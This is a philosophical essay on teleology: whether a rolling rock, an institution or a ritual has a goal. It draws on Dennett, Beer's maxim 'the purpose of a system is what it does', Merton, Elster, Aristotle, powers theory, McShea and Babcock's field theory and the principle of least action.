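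An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but Dennett holds that the facts about whether it succeeds are "perfectly objective." He accepts that two different sets of beliefs and desires may sometimes predict a person's behaviour about equally well. In that case, he says, there may be no fact about which set she really has, but it is still a fact that both predict her behaviour well and that others don't.

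This answers part of Rajcic and Søgaard's charge. A score may describe a relation between a model and a system, but relations can be facts. The rock's kinetic energy also depends on what the observer treats as standing still, and nobody infers that it exists only in the observer's mind. Physicists, however, have an exact rule for converting one observer's figure into another's, so the driver and the person in the field can reconcile theirs. Two observers who give the rock scores of 0 and 20 have no such rule. They have to decide whether a rock's direction is a choice, and they can't settle that by comparing scores.

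Dennett's idea of patterns helps with the rock. A Martian who tracked its particles might not notice that rocks of every shape, by every route, end up low down. That is a real pattern, but the Martian could describe it using gravity and energy, without mentioning what rocks want. A stockbroker's orders share no such common mechanism. Plants fall between the two. Some bend their stems toward the light, some turn their leaves and some climb trees, and "the plant is after light" covers all of these more briefly than a list of the mechanisms would.

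This defence of the plant's goals would not help Rand, because the goal that best predicts an organism's behaviour need not be its own survival. For example, we can better predict when a bee will sting by assuming that it is protecting its hive than by assuming that it is preserving its own life.

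## Reading an institution's purpose from its results

People also attribute goals to organisations, which often publish them in advance. A published goal may be a poor guide to what the organisation does, so the British management consultant Stafford Beer advised observers to look at results instead. His maxim, from *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), was that "the purpose of a system is what it does." Taken literally, this applies the result reading to institutions, and Beer adopted it deliberately.

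Stafford Beer, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations, coined the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID* (Harish, 2022) quotes his reasoning that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it consistently fails to do. In a 2001 address, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), Beer called the maxim a better starting point than the usual assumptions about good intentions. He wanted people to stop trusting stated aims that an organisation constantly fails to meet, such as a company's claim to put safety first when its workers keep getting hurt.

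Beer's own examples are half joking. A car company moved spare parts between garages so slowly that his car would break down in a new way before the first part arrived. The company may have wanted to avoid tying up money in stock, but to Beer it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He also concluded that the railway network existed to discourage him from travelling, since the nearest mainline station was forty miles from his home. He granted that such conclusions might be absurd, but thought they supported his view that it is the observer who attributes a purpose to a system.

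### The hospital and the buses

In April 2025 the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If the maxim were true, he argued, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. In fact the hospital tries to cure as many patients as possible, but cancer is hard to cure. The buses exist to carry people, and the carbon dioxide is a side effect.

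This has the same form as Huemer's argument about the rock:

1. Whatever a system does is its purpose.
2. A cancer hospital cures two-thirds of its patients and fails to cure the rest.
3. So its purpose is to cure two-thirds of its patients and fail to cure the rest.

The conclusion is absurd and line 2 is true, so line 1 must be false. But the rock has no goal, whereas everyone agrees that hospitals and bus systems have purposes. Alexander's examples therefore resemble Huemer's point about body heat, because they show that the maxim can't distinguish a system's purpose from its other results. The hospital example also shows that, under the maxim, no system could fail. Alexander adds that the maxim would imply that the army of any country defeated by another existed to lose.

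Beer's remark about constant failure is a weaker claim than the maxim. It rules out purposes that a system consistently fails to achieve, but it doesn't make every result a purpose, so the buses' carbon dioxide is no objection to it. Alexander rejects this weaker claim too in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a reply to his readers on Astral Codex Ten whose title abbreviates the maxim. He thinks Iran's intelligence agency consistently fails to keep Israel out of the country's nuclear programme. But if we assume that keeping Israel out is its purpose, we can predict that its officers will question security staff and try to intercept messages. Without that assumption, we would have no reason to expect these actions over any others.

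One reader accepted the conclusion about the hospital. He argued that a hospital with its money, doctors and approved drugs is designed to cure 66 per cent of its patients, and that one designed to cure 99 per cent would look very different. Alexander's answer works much like Powers's test for a controlled quantity. Suppose the cure rate is about to rise to 70 per cent. If the hospital were aiming at 66, its managers would welcome a plan to prevent the rise, such as getting a recovering alcoholic on the staff to start drinking again. They would actually fire anyone who proposed this, but they would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to raise the rate. The budget helps explain why the hospital cures no more than 66 per cent, but that doesn't make 66 per cent its goal.

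Alexander allows that talk of purpose can make sense for a system that nobody designed and contains no people. This concession is surprising, since a rolling rock fits that description, but the reader he was answering meant systems that keep working toward a result when someone pushes against them. Adding this persistence requirement to the maxim rules out kinetic energy as the rock's purpose, but the ball in the bowl would still count as having a purpose.

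### What persistence shows about the people in charge

Other readers defended the maxim as a point about evidence. One noted that Beer, as a consultant, spent his career listening to clients defend failing systems by restating what the systems were for. This reader argued that people who know what a system leads to and keep it running have tacitly accepted the outcome. He quoted a joke about a man who gets another outdoor cat from the shelter each time coyotes eat the last one. The man's neighbour tells him that he is just feeding shelter cats to coyotes. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further and recommends starting from the assumption that somebody designed the system to produce exactly the results it does.

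The man with the cats presumably doesn't want to feed coyotes, and would be glad if they moved away. His behaviour shows only that he would rather lose cats than keep them indoors. He foresees the result and accepts it without aiming at it, just as Bratman's runner accepts that the marathon will wear down his shoes. Still, his acceptance matters to anyone deciding whether to let him have another cat, and asking him whether he loves animals wouldn't reveal it.

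A persistent result reveals more about what an institution's managers want when they could easily change it. Suppose a government office takes ninety days to answer applications, and an observer suspects that the managers want the delay because it discourages people from applying. Assume, for illustration, that managers who wanted the delay would keep it 95 per cent of the time. If ending it meant doubling the staff, managers who disliked it might still keep it 80 per cent of the time, so its persistence would favour the suspicion by only 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. If a free change to the application form would halve the delay, managers who disliked the delay might refuse the change only 5 per cent of the time, so a refusal would favour the suspicion by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. A hospital's cure rate is weak evidence about what its managers want because they cannot easily raise it.

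The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant offered Alexander a similar test, based on the doctrine of double effect. She asks whether the system would switch to doing the good without the bad if it could. She thinks a cancer hospital would, but that the system created by a US law requiring environmental reviews would not. Alexander finds the test interesting but wonders who would be doing the switching. If a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive, the donors might support the change and the chief executive might oppose it. Even an observer who knew what each of them wanted might not know what to call the charity's purpose.

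Sometimes the people who could change a result never hear about it. The economist Dan Davies calls an arrangement an "accountability sink" if it prevents the people affected by a decision from influencing the system behind it. A Working Library gives the example of a hospitality company where someone senior cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest then finds that her room isn't ready. The clerk can offer her a voucher, but neither of them can reach the person who made the cut. DeLong (2024), discussing Davies's book, writes that in such cases there is no one to blame and the system has no way of detecting the problem. This may be too generous to some executives. If an executive closed the complaints line to avoid hearing from guests, that would be evidence of what he was willing to accept.

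A result can also persist when everyone knows about it and nobody wants it. Alexander describes groups in San Francisco that build shelters for homeless people and others that try to stop the police from forcing people into shelters. He thinks each group does roughly what it claims, but they work against each other, and this prolongs homelessness. An observer who treated them all as one system would conclude that its goal is to prolong homelessness, though none of the groups has that goal.

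### Latent functions

Sociologists already had terms for results that differ from people's aims. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1957), in *Manifest and Latent Functions*, complained that his colleagues often confused the motives for a practice with its consequences. He defines a function as a consequence that helps a specified person, group or society adjust or adapt. A function is manifest if people intended it, and latent if they neither intended nor recognised it. For example, people punish a thief because of what the punishment will do to him. Merton quotes the philosopher George Herbert Mead's observation that hostility toward lawbreakers also unites the rest of the community, and treats this unity as a latent function.

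Beer's maxim replaces an institution's stated aim with its result, while Merton records both. Merton also counts a consequence as a function only if it helps someone. The historian Jerry Muller points out in *A Mertonian Toolkit* that an institution can help some groups and harm others, so anyone who claims it has a function needs to say for whom.

A latent function doesn't necessarily explain why a practice exists. Punishing a thief may unite a town, even if the town would have punished him without that effect. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), Jon Elster distinguishes three claims that are easily confused. The weakest is that institutions often have latent functions, which hardly anyone would deny. A stronger claim is that an institution's latent function explains why it exists, and the strongest is that every institution has a function that explains it.

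Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), sets a demanding standard for the stronger claim. An effect explains a practice by its function for a group only if all of these are true:

1. The practice has the effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who carry out the practice don't intend the effect.
4. The members of the group don't recognise the effect, or at least don't realise that the practice causes it.
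5. The effect maintains the practice through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

The third and fourth conditions exclude cases with a simpler explanation, in which people keep up a practice because they want its effect. The fifth is a version of Wright's requirement that behaviour occur because of its result, but Elster also asks how the result keeps the practice going.

Elster thinks social scientists rarely demonstrate this feedback. Natural selection gives biologists a reason to assume that a feature of an organism has a function until someone shows otherwise. No equally general process maintains institutions, so a sociologist has to demonstrate the feedback in each case. Elster is so impatient with biological analogies that he includes Merton in his "cabinet of horrors of scientific thought."

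Elster's standard also counts against a common Marxist argument that the state serves the capitalist class even when it acts against capitalists' immediate interests, because they gain in the long run. Elster replies that if the state survives because of its effects on capitalists, the early losses should make it change or disappear before the later gains arrive. Only someone who foresees the gains can accept the losses for their sake. The argument therefore requires a planner, and without evidence of one it becomes a conspiracy theory. Alexander makes a similar complaint about Beer's maxim, which he says people use on social media to claim that whatever result they most dislike must be deliberate.

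The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanation in Marxism, thought Elster was asking too much. In his view, people can have good evidence that an effect explains a practice before they know the mechanism, just as naturalists could reasonably explain an animal's features by their usefulness before Darwin. This seems right, but the evidence still has to show that the practice depends on the effect, not just that someone benefits.

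### Testing a rain ceremony

Merton's own example is the ceremonies that the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona, hold to produce rain. Meteorologists agree that the ceremonies don't produce rain, but Merton warns against dismissing them as superstition, because they may have the latent function of strengthening the group's unity by bringing its scattered members together. To show that this effect explains why the Hopi hold the ceremonies, an investigator would need evidence for each of Elster's conditions.

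She could measure unity, perhaps by how readily households share food, before and after each ceremony. She could also compare villages that still hold the ceremonies with villages that have given them up, though united villages may just be better at organising ceremonies. She would then have to show that unity benefits the group she has named. If it mainly helped the elders control younger people, the elders would be the ones who benefit, and she would have to trace the feedback through them.

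She could learn what the participants intend by asking them and looking at when they hold the ceremonies. If the timing depends on the season and the state of the crops, they probably want rain. But if they also hold a ceremony whenever a quarrel divides the village, unity is one of their goals, and Elster's kind of explanation doesn't apply. The condition that nobody recognises the effect may be the hardest to meet, because people who gather every year are likely to notice that it brings them closer together.

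For the feedback loop, suppose that 100 villages hold the ceremony and that it strengthens unity in 50 of them. In those 50, enough people turn up to dance and to teach the songs to children, and only 2 per cent of the villages drop the ceremony each decade. In the other 50, the rate is 20 per cent. After a century, the numbers still holding it would be

50 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 41

50 × 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 5

Records like these would suggest that the ceremony lasts because it unites people. The investigator would still need to check whether the more united villages keep all their old customs, including ones that don't unite people.

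If both groups dropped the ceremony at the same rate, greater unity would be a by-product, even if it was welcome. Something else would be keeping the ceremony going, possibly rain. If people dance shortly before the rains usually arrive, rain will often follow, and the dancing will seem to work.

The ceremony also tires the dancers and flattens the ground, but neither result plausibly keeps it going. If visitors spent money at a shop in the next town, the shopkeeper would benefit without any dancer intending it, but this benefit would be a by-product unless it helped to maintain the ceremony. If the shopkeeper noticed the extra trade and began to pay the dancers' expenses, there would be a feedback loop, but the trade would now be his goal in the ordinary sense. Unity could become a goal in the same way if villagers who no longer expected rain read Merton and decided to keep dancing because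 it holds the village together.

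## Views on which a rolling rock does have an end

The Hopi dancers want rain for their crops, and Aristotle asked in the *Physics* whether the rain itself falls for the sake of the crops. He gives an opponent's argument that vapour rises, cools, turns to water and has to fall, and the corn then happens to grow. If the rain also rots the corn on someone's threshing floor, nobody thinks it fell in order to do that. The rotten corn plays the same role here as the mud under Huemer's storm cloud.

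Aristotle argues that what happens always or for the most part doesn't happen by chance, and so must happen for an end. His main example is that front teeth regularly come up sharp enough to tear food and back teeth broad enough to grind it. Scholars still disagree about whether he meant the argument to cover winter rain, which is also regular. Regularity alone doesn't seem enough to show that a result is an end, since winter rain makes mud as regularly as it waters corn.

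### Natural places

Aristotle thought that heavy bodies have an end. He explained their fall by the tendency of earth to return to its natural place at the centre of the universe, which he believed was also the Earth's centre. As Glick points out in *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, this doesn't give the bodies minds or intentions. The rolling rock's end would be to reach that place, not to gain kinetic energy. Aristotle believed that a heavy body speeds up as it nears its place, so speeding up only accompanies its approach. The valley floor would not be the end either, because the ground there stops the rock about 6,400 kilometres short of the centre.

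Aristotle mocked a poet who called death the end for which a man was born, because not everything that comes last is an end, "but only that which is best." So on his view the rock's natural place is good in some sense, and an Aristotelian could accept a version of Huemer's conclusion. Aristotle still distinguished the rock from an animal, since he thought that an animal moves itself, while a heavy body only has in it a source of being moved. Rand drew a similar contrast, but she used it to deny that the rock has goals.

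In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued that bodies without knowledge act for an end, because they nearly always act in the same way and reach what is best. He concluded that an intelligent being directs them, as an archer directs an arrow. He also held that whatever acts for an end acts for some good. He could have accepted that a rolling rock has an end, though he would have said that God directs it there.

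Newton's physics has no natural places, and a rock released on the Moon falls to the Moon. Some modern followers of Aquinas therefore defend a much weaker view. The Thomistic Institute describes at least five levels of natural teleology. At the lowest, a cause merely points to its characteristic effect or range of effects, as the phosphorus in a match head points to flame and heat. Kinetic energy comes closest to being an end at this level, since a round, heavy thing characteristically speeds up when put on a slope. But the Institute denies that phosphorus must therefore serve the rest of the universe as an eye serves an animal, and this pointing doesn't make the flame good for the match.

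### Powers and cycles

Many philosophers with no interest in Aquinas accept a similar idea about powers. A power is a property that we identify by what it is a power to do, which they call its manifestation. Fragility is directed at breaking, even in a glass that never breaks. The philosopher George Molnar, in a book published in 2003 after his death, pointed out that thoughts can also be directed at something that doesn't exist, such as a unicorn. He concluded that powers have intentionality, the "aboutness" of thoughts, so even an electron's charge has it.

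In his survey of the debate, Tugby sides with Molnar's critics. People can think about absent things because they represent them, but an electron doesn't represent anything. A person can also think about a thing without doing anything to bring it about, whereas a power tends to produce its manifestation once triggered. Tugby prefers a 2017 proposal by Kroll, who drops the comparison with thought and treats directedness as basic. For Kroll, to be disposed to break when struck is to be in a state directed at the end of breaking when struck. Once the power is triggered and a process begins, the process will reach that end unless something interrupts it. Some critics reply that "directed at an end" is no clearer than "disposed", so Kroll may only have given fragility a new name.

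Tugby's example of mass shows what the rock's end might be. Physicists describe mass by its gravitational and inertial behaviour. The Earth pulls the 100-kilogram rock with a force of 981 newtons, whether the rock is rolling or lying in a hollow. If this pull is the manifestation of the rock's mass, a rock that never moves manifests that power completely, so the power isn't directed at kinetic energy or at the valley floor.

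Someone could say the rock has a separate power to gain kinetic energy on a slope, but could just as easily say it has a power to flatten shrubs. Tugby quotes a comparable case from the philosopher Edward Feser, in which a bear's DNA points to fur and large size but not to being a good football mascot, although it helps to cause all three. To exclude ends such as flattening shrubs or being a good mascot, a believer in powers needs a rule about which powers exist. Tugby accepts higher-level properties only when they help explain something. That is sensible, but it means we must decide what explains the rock's behaviour before we can say what its ends are.

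Tugby wouldn't call any of these ends a goal. He reserves that word for the plastic and persistent powers of complex systems, such as those with feedback, and says that an electron's charge is merely end-directed. He also sets aside the question of value. He seems able to do so, because a fragile glass is directed at breaking even though breaking isn't good for it.

David Oderberg, who co-wrote *Mistakes in action*, looks for ends in larger inorganic processes. In the rock cycle, molten rock hardens, weather breaks it up, rivers carry the pieces away, and heat and pressure turn buried sediment into new rock or melt it again. A comment on the blog of Feser (2016) quotes Oderberg's view that for such a cycle to occur, "certain kinds of thing have to play certain kinds of role." This offers an answer to Huemer's cloud example, since rain has the role of returning water to the ground in the water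 cycle and mud has none. The rolling rock would have the role of carrying material downhill, and its kinetic energy would matter only so far as it helped the rock do that.

The same commenter asks what determines that these events carry out this cycle and not some other process. A geologist with unusual interests could describe a cycle in which plants grow on a hill, rocks crush them, and the rotting remains feed new plants. The rock's role would then be to flatten shrubs. To answer that the rock cycle is the more important pattern, Oderberg would need a reason that doesn't depend on what geologists find interesting.

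A role in the cycle also doesn't give the rock interests, since the cycle grinds rocks to sand. Oderberg insists on distinguishing inorganic from organic teleology. He thinks earlier thinkers mistakenly applied the organic kind wholesale to lifeless things, and that this mistake did much to provoke the revolt against teleology.

### Direction from a surrounding field

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock look for the source of direction outside the thing that moves. In their field theory, a field is a physical structure that spreads over a region and influences smaller things anywhere inside it. A torpedo can turn back toward a ship from anywhere in the field because the ship's sound is present throughout it. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) call direction from a field "upper direction" and contrast it with "lateral direction",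 which comes from collisions with things of about the same size. On this theory, persistence and plasticity are signs of a goal but don't define one.

On a hillside, the field is the Earth's gravity, and a stump that knocks the rock sideways supplies lateral direction. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, says that a ball in a bowl has a goal "just barely" and that a falling rock has even less of one, because it can hardly leave its path. A rock that bounces down a rough slope is probably somewhere between the two. McShea and Babcock's essay *Elusive but everywhere* calls a falling rock "minimally, negligibly" goal-directed.

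Kinetic energy is not the goal on this view either, because gravity directs the rock toward the Earth's centre and doesn't restore the energy the rock loses on rough ground. The exact goal is harder to identify. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, say that a thrown ball lacks persistence because it doesn't return to its old path after a gust of wind. But the ball still comes down. Likewise, a rock that hits a bump keeps descending but doesn't return to its old path. So the rock is persistent only if we describe its path loosely, as downward.

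Babcock answers those who deny that the ball has a goal because simple laws explain its motion. Ernst Mayr, for example, called a rock's fall "teleomatic", meaning that it reaches its end by natural law without any built-in program. Babcock says that if scientists discovered a law that predicted a microbe's search for food almost perfectly, the microbe would become less mysterious but not less goal-directed. That seems right, and it shows that we shouldn't deny something a goal just because we can predict it, but it doesn't show that the ball had a goal.

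The comparison between gravity and sound is the weakest part of the theory. Sound gives the torpedo a signal, and the torpedo's engine moves it. If an engineer reversed the connections to the rudder, the torpedo would steer away from the ship in the same field of sound. Similarly, some bacteria swim toward oxygen and others away from it. So a field can't determine a goal by itself, and McShea and Babcock agree that a system needs internal mechanisms to respond to it. Gravity pulls the rock down instead of giving it a signal, and the rock has no connections that anyone could reverse.

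McShea and Babcock also argue that if only living things could have goals, life would seem to contain something that isn't purely physical. This doesn't follow. A radio and a stone are both purely physical, but only the radio can receive a broadcast, because of how its parts are arranged.

### Paths of least action

Physics seems to offer another way to give the rock an end. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that light passing from air into water takes the quickest path between two points. It bends as a lifeguard's route would if she ran along the beach before swimming, because she runs faster than she swims. Physicists later found a similar principle for moving bodies. They define a quantity called the action, where T is kinetic energy and V is potential energy:

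S = ∫ (T − V) dt

The body takes a path for which the action is stationary, written δS = 0. This means a slight change in the path barely changes the action, just as a small step barely changes your height at the bottom of a dip or the top of a hill.

Suppose the 20-metre hill is an even slope 40 metres long. The 100-kilogram sphere, rolling from rest without slipping, reaches the foot in about 4.78 seconds. We can compare this with two imaginary descents that start and finish at the same places and times. Dividing the action by the time gives the average kinetic energy minus the average potential energy, here in joules:

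| Descent | Average T | Average V | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual, speeding up steadily | 6,540 | 13,080 | −6,540 |
| Constant speed | 4,905 | 9,810 | −4,905 |
| Slow start, fast finish | 8,829 | 14,715 | −5,886 |

In the last descent, the rock starts slowly, and the distance it covers grows with the cube of the time. The actual descent has the lowest action of the three, but the slow-starting one has a higher average kinetic energy, and the rock would reach the foot with 44,145 joules instead of 19,620. No real rock could descend this way without an extra push, but the principle compares the real path with impossible ones. So if anything here is the rock's end, it is not kinetic energy.

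A rolling rock doesn't pursue a low action just because its motion fits the principle of least action. Pierre-Louis Maupertuis, who proposed an early version of the principle in 1744, thought it worthy of the Supreme Being. But under a wide range of conditions, it is equivalent to Newton's laws, which give the same descent from the forces on the rock at each moment, without reference to where it will finish. Changing the mathematical form adds nothing to the rock that could make it prefer one path. The same reasoning would also make low action an end of every body the principle covers, so it can't distinguish things that pursue ends from things that merely move.

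Glick doesn't rely on this equivalence, because he thinks the principle may explain things in its own right. He has other reasons to doubt that it describes a goal. The action must be stationary but isn't always the lowest possible, so the principle doesn't show that nature is efficient. The calculation also takes both ends of the path as premises. The foot of the hill appears in the table because I put it there, and I could have used a point halfway down. A stationary action is also a feature of the whole journey, not a state that the rock reaches later. Glick compares the principle to the conservation of energy, which limits how things can change without giving them a goal. He doesn't rule out a broader sense of teleology that would include it.

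Gondran and Gondran (2012), in *The Principle of Least Action as Interpreted by Nature and by the Observer*, separate two kinds of action. An observer uses the first, which involves final causes, to work out a path afterwards, when the endpoint is known. They think nature seems to use the second, which involves no final causes. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that the old teleological reading failed because nobody could give it a coherent mathematical form.

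The principle doesn't make the resting place an end either. Its standard form assumes that the forces holding a system to its path do no work, which excludes many cases of friction, as Butterfield explains in *Between Laws and Models* (2004). Rolling without slipping can meet this condition, but a real rock comes to rest because it loses energy to the ground.

Ernest Nagel drew a different lesson from such principles. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel argued that teleological language can't be special to biology, since physicists can state mechanics in it too. This is a good point about language, but it counts against inferring goals from the equations. Brock and Kampourakis (2022), in *A Justification of Legitimate Teleological Explanations in Physics Education*, defend some uses of such language in teaching but warn that students may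 take it to mean that lifeless objects act intentionally.

### Ends everywhere

If everything has an end, having one can't explain how the thirsty woman differs from the rock. Molière mocked a related fault in a play where a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A believer in powers can reply that this at least identifies the opium, rather than the warm bed, as the cause, but it explains very little until a chemist finds out how opium works.

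McShea and Babcock reply that goals come in degrees. This is reasonable in principle, since everything has a temperature and calling soup hot is still informative. But a scale of goals has to put things in a sensible order. Babcock ranks them by persistence and plasticity, yet by the formulas McShea developed with Lee, a rock on an even slope scores higher on both than a bacterium. Babcock avoids this result by instead measuring how far a thing can stray from its path and still return.

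In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) offer a better way to separate the cases, by distinguishing being goal-directed from being self-directed. They say that a thing's degree of agency depends on how many fields it contains and how deeply they are nested. A woman has hormones that act throughout her body and, they suggest, wants that direct her thinking. A rock contains no such fields. But then the difference between her and the rock is her internal organisation, not direction by an outside field.

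Distinguishing kinds of ends has a similar limit. Tugby can say that the rock's mass is directed at an end and that the woman has a goal, but he needs plasticity, persistence and feedback to explain the difference.

None of this would help Rand, who held that a rock has no values at all. She defined a value as whatever a thing acts to gain, so if goals come in degrees, lower ground is a value for the rock, though only to a negligible degree. McShea and Babcock can accept that the rock has a slight goal because they don't define value in terms of goals.
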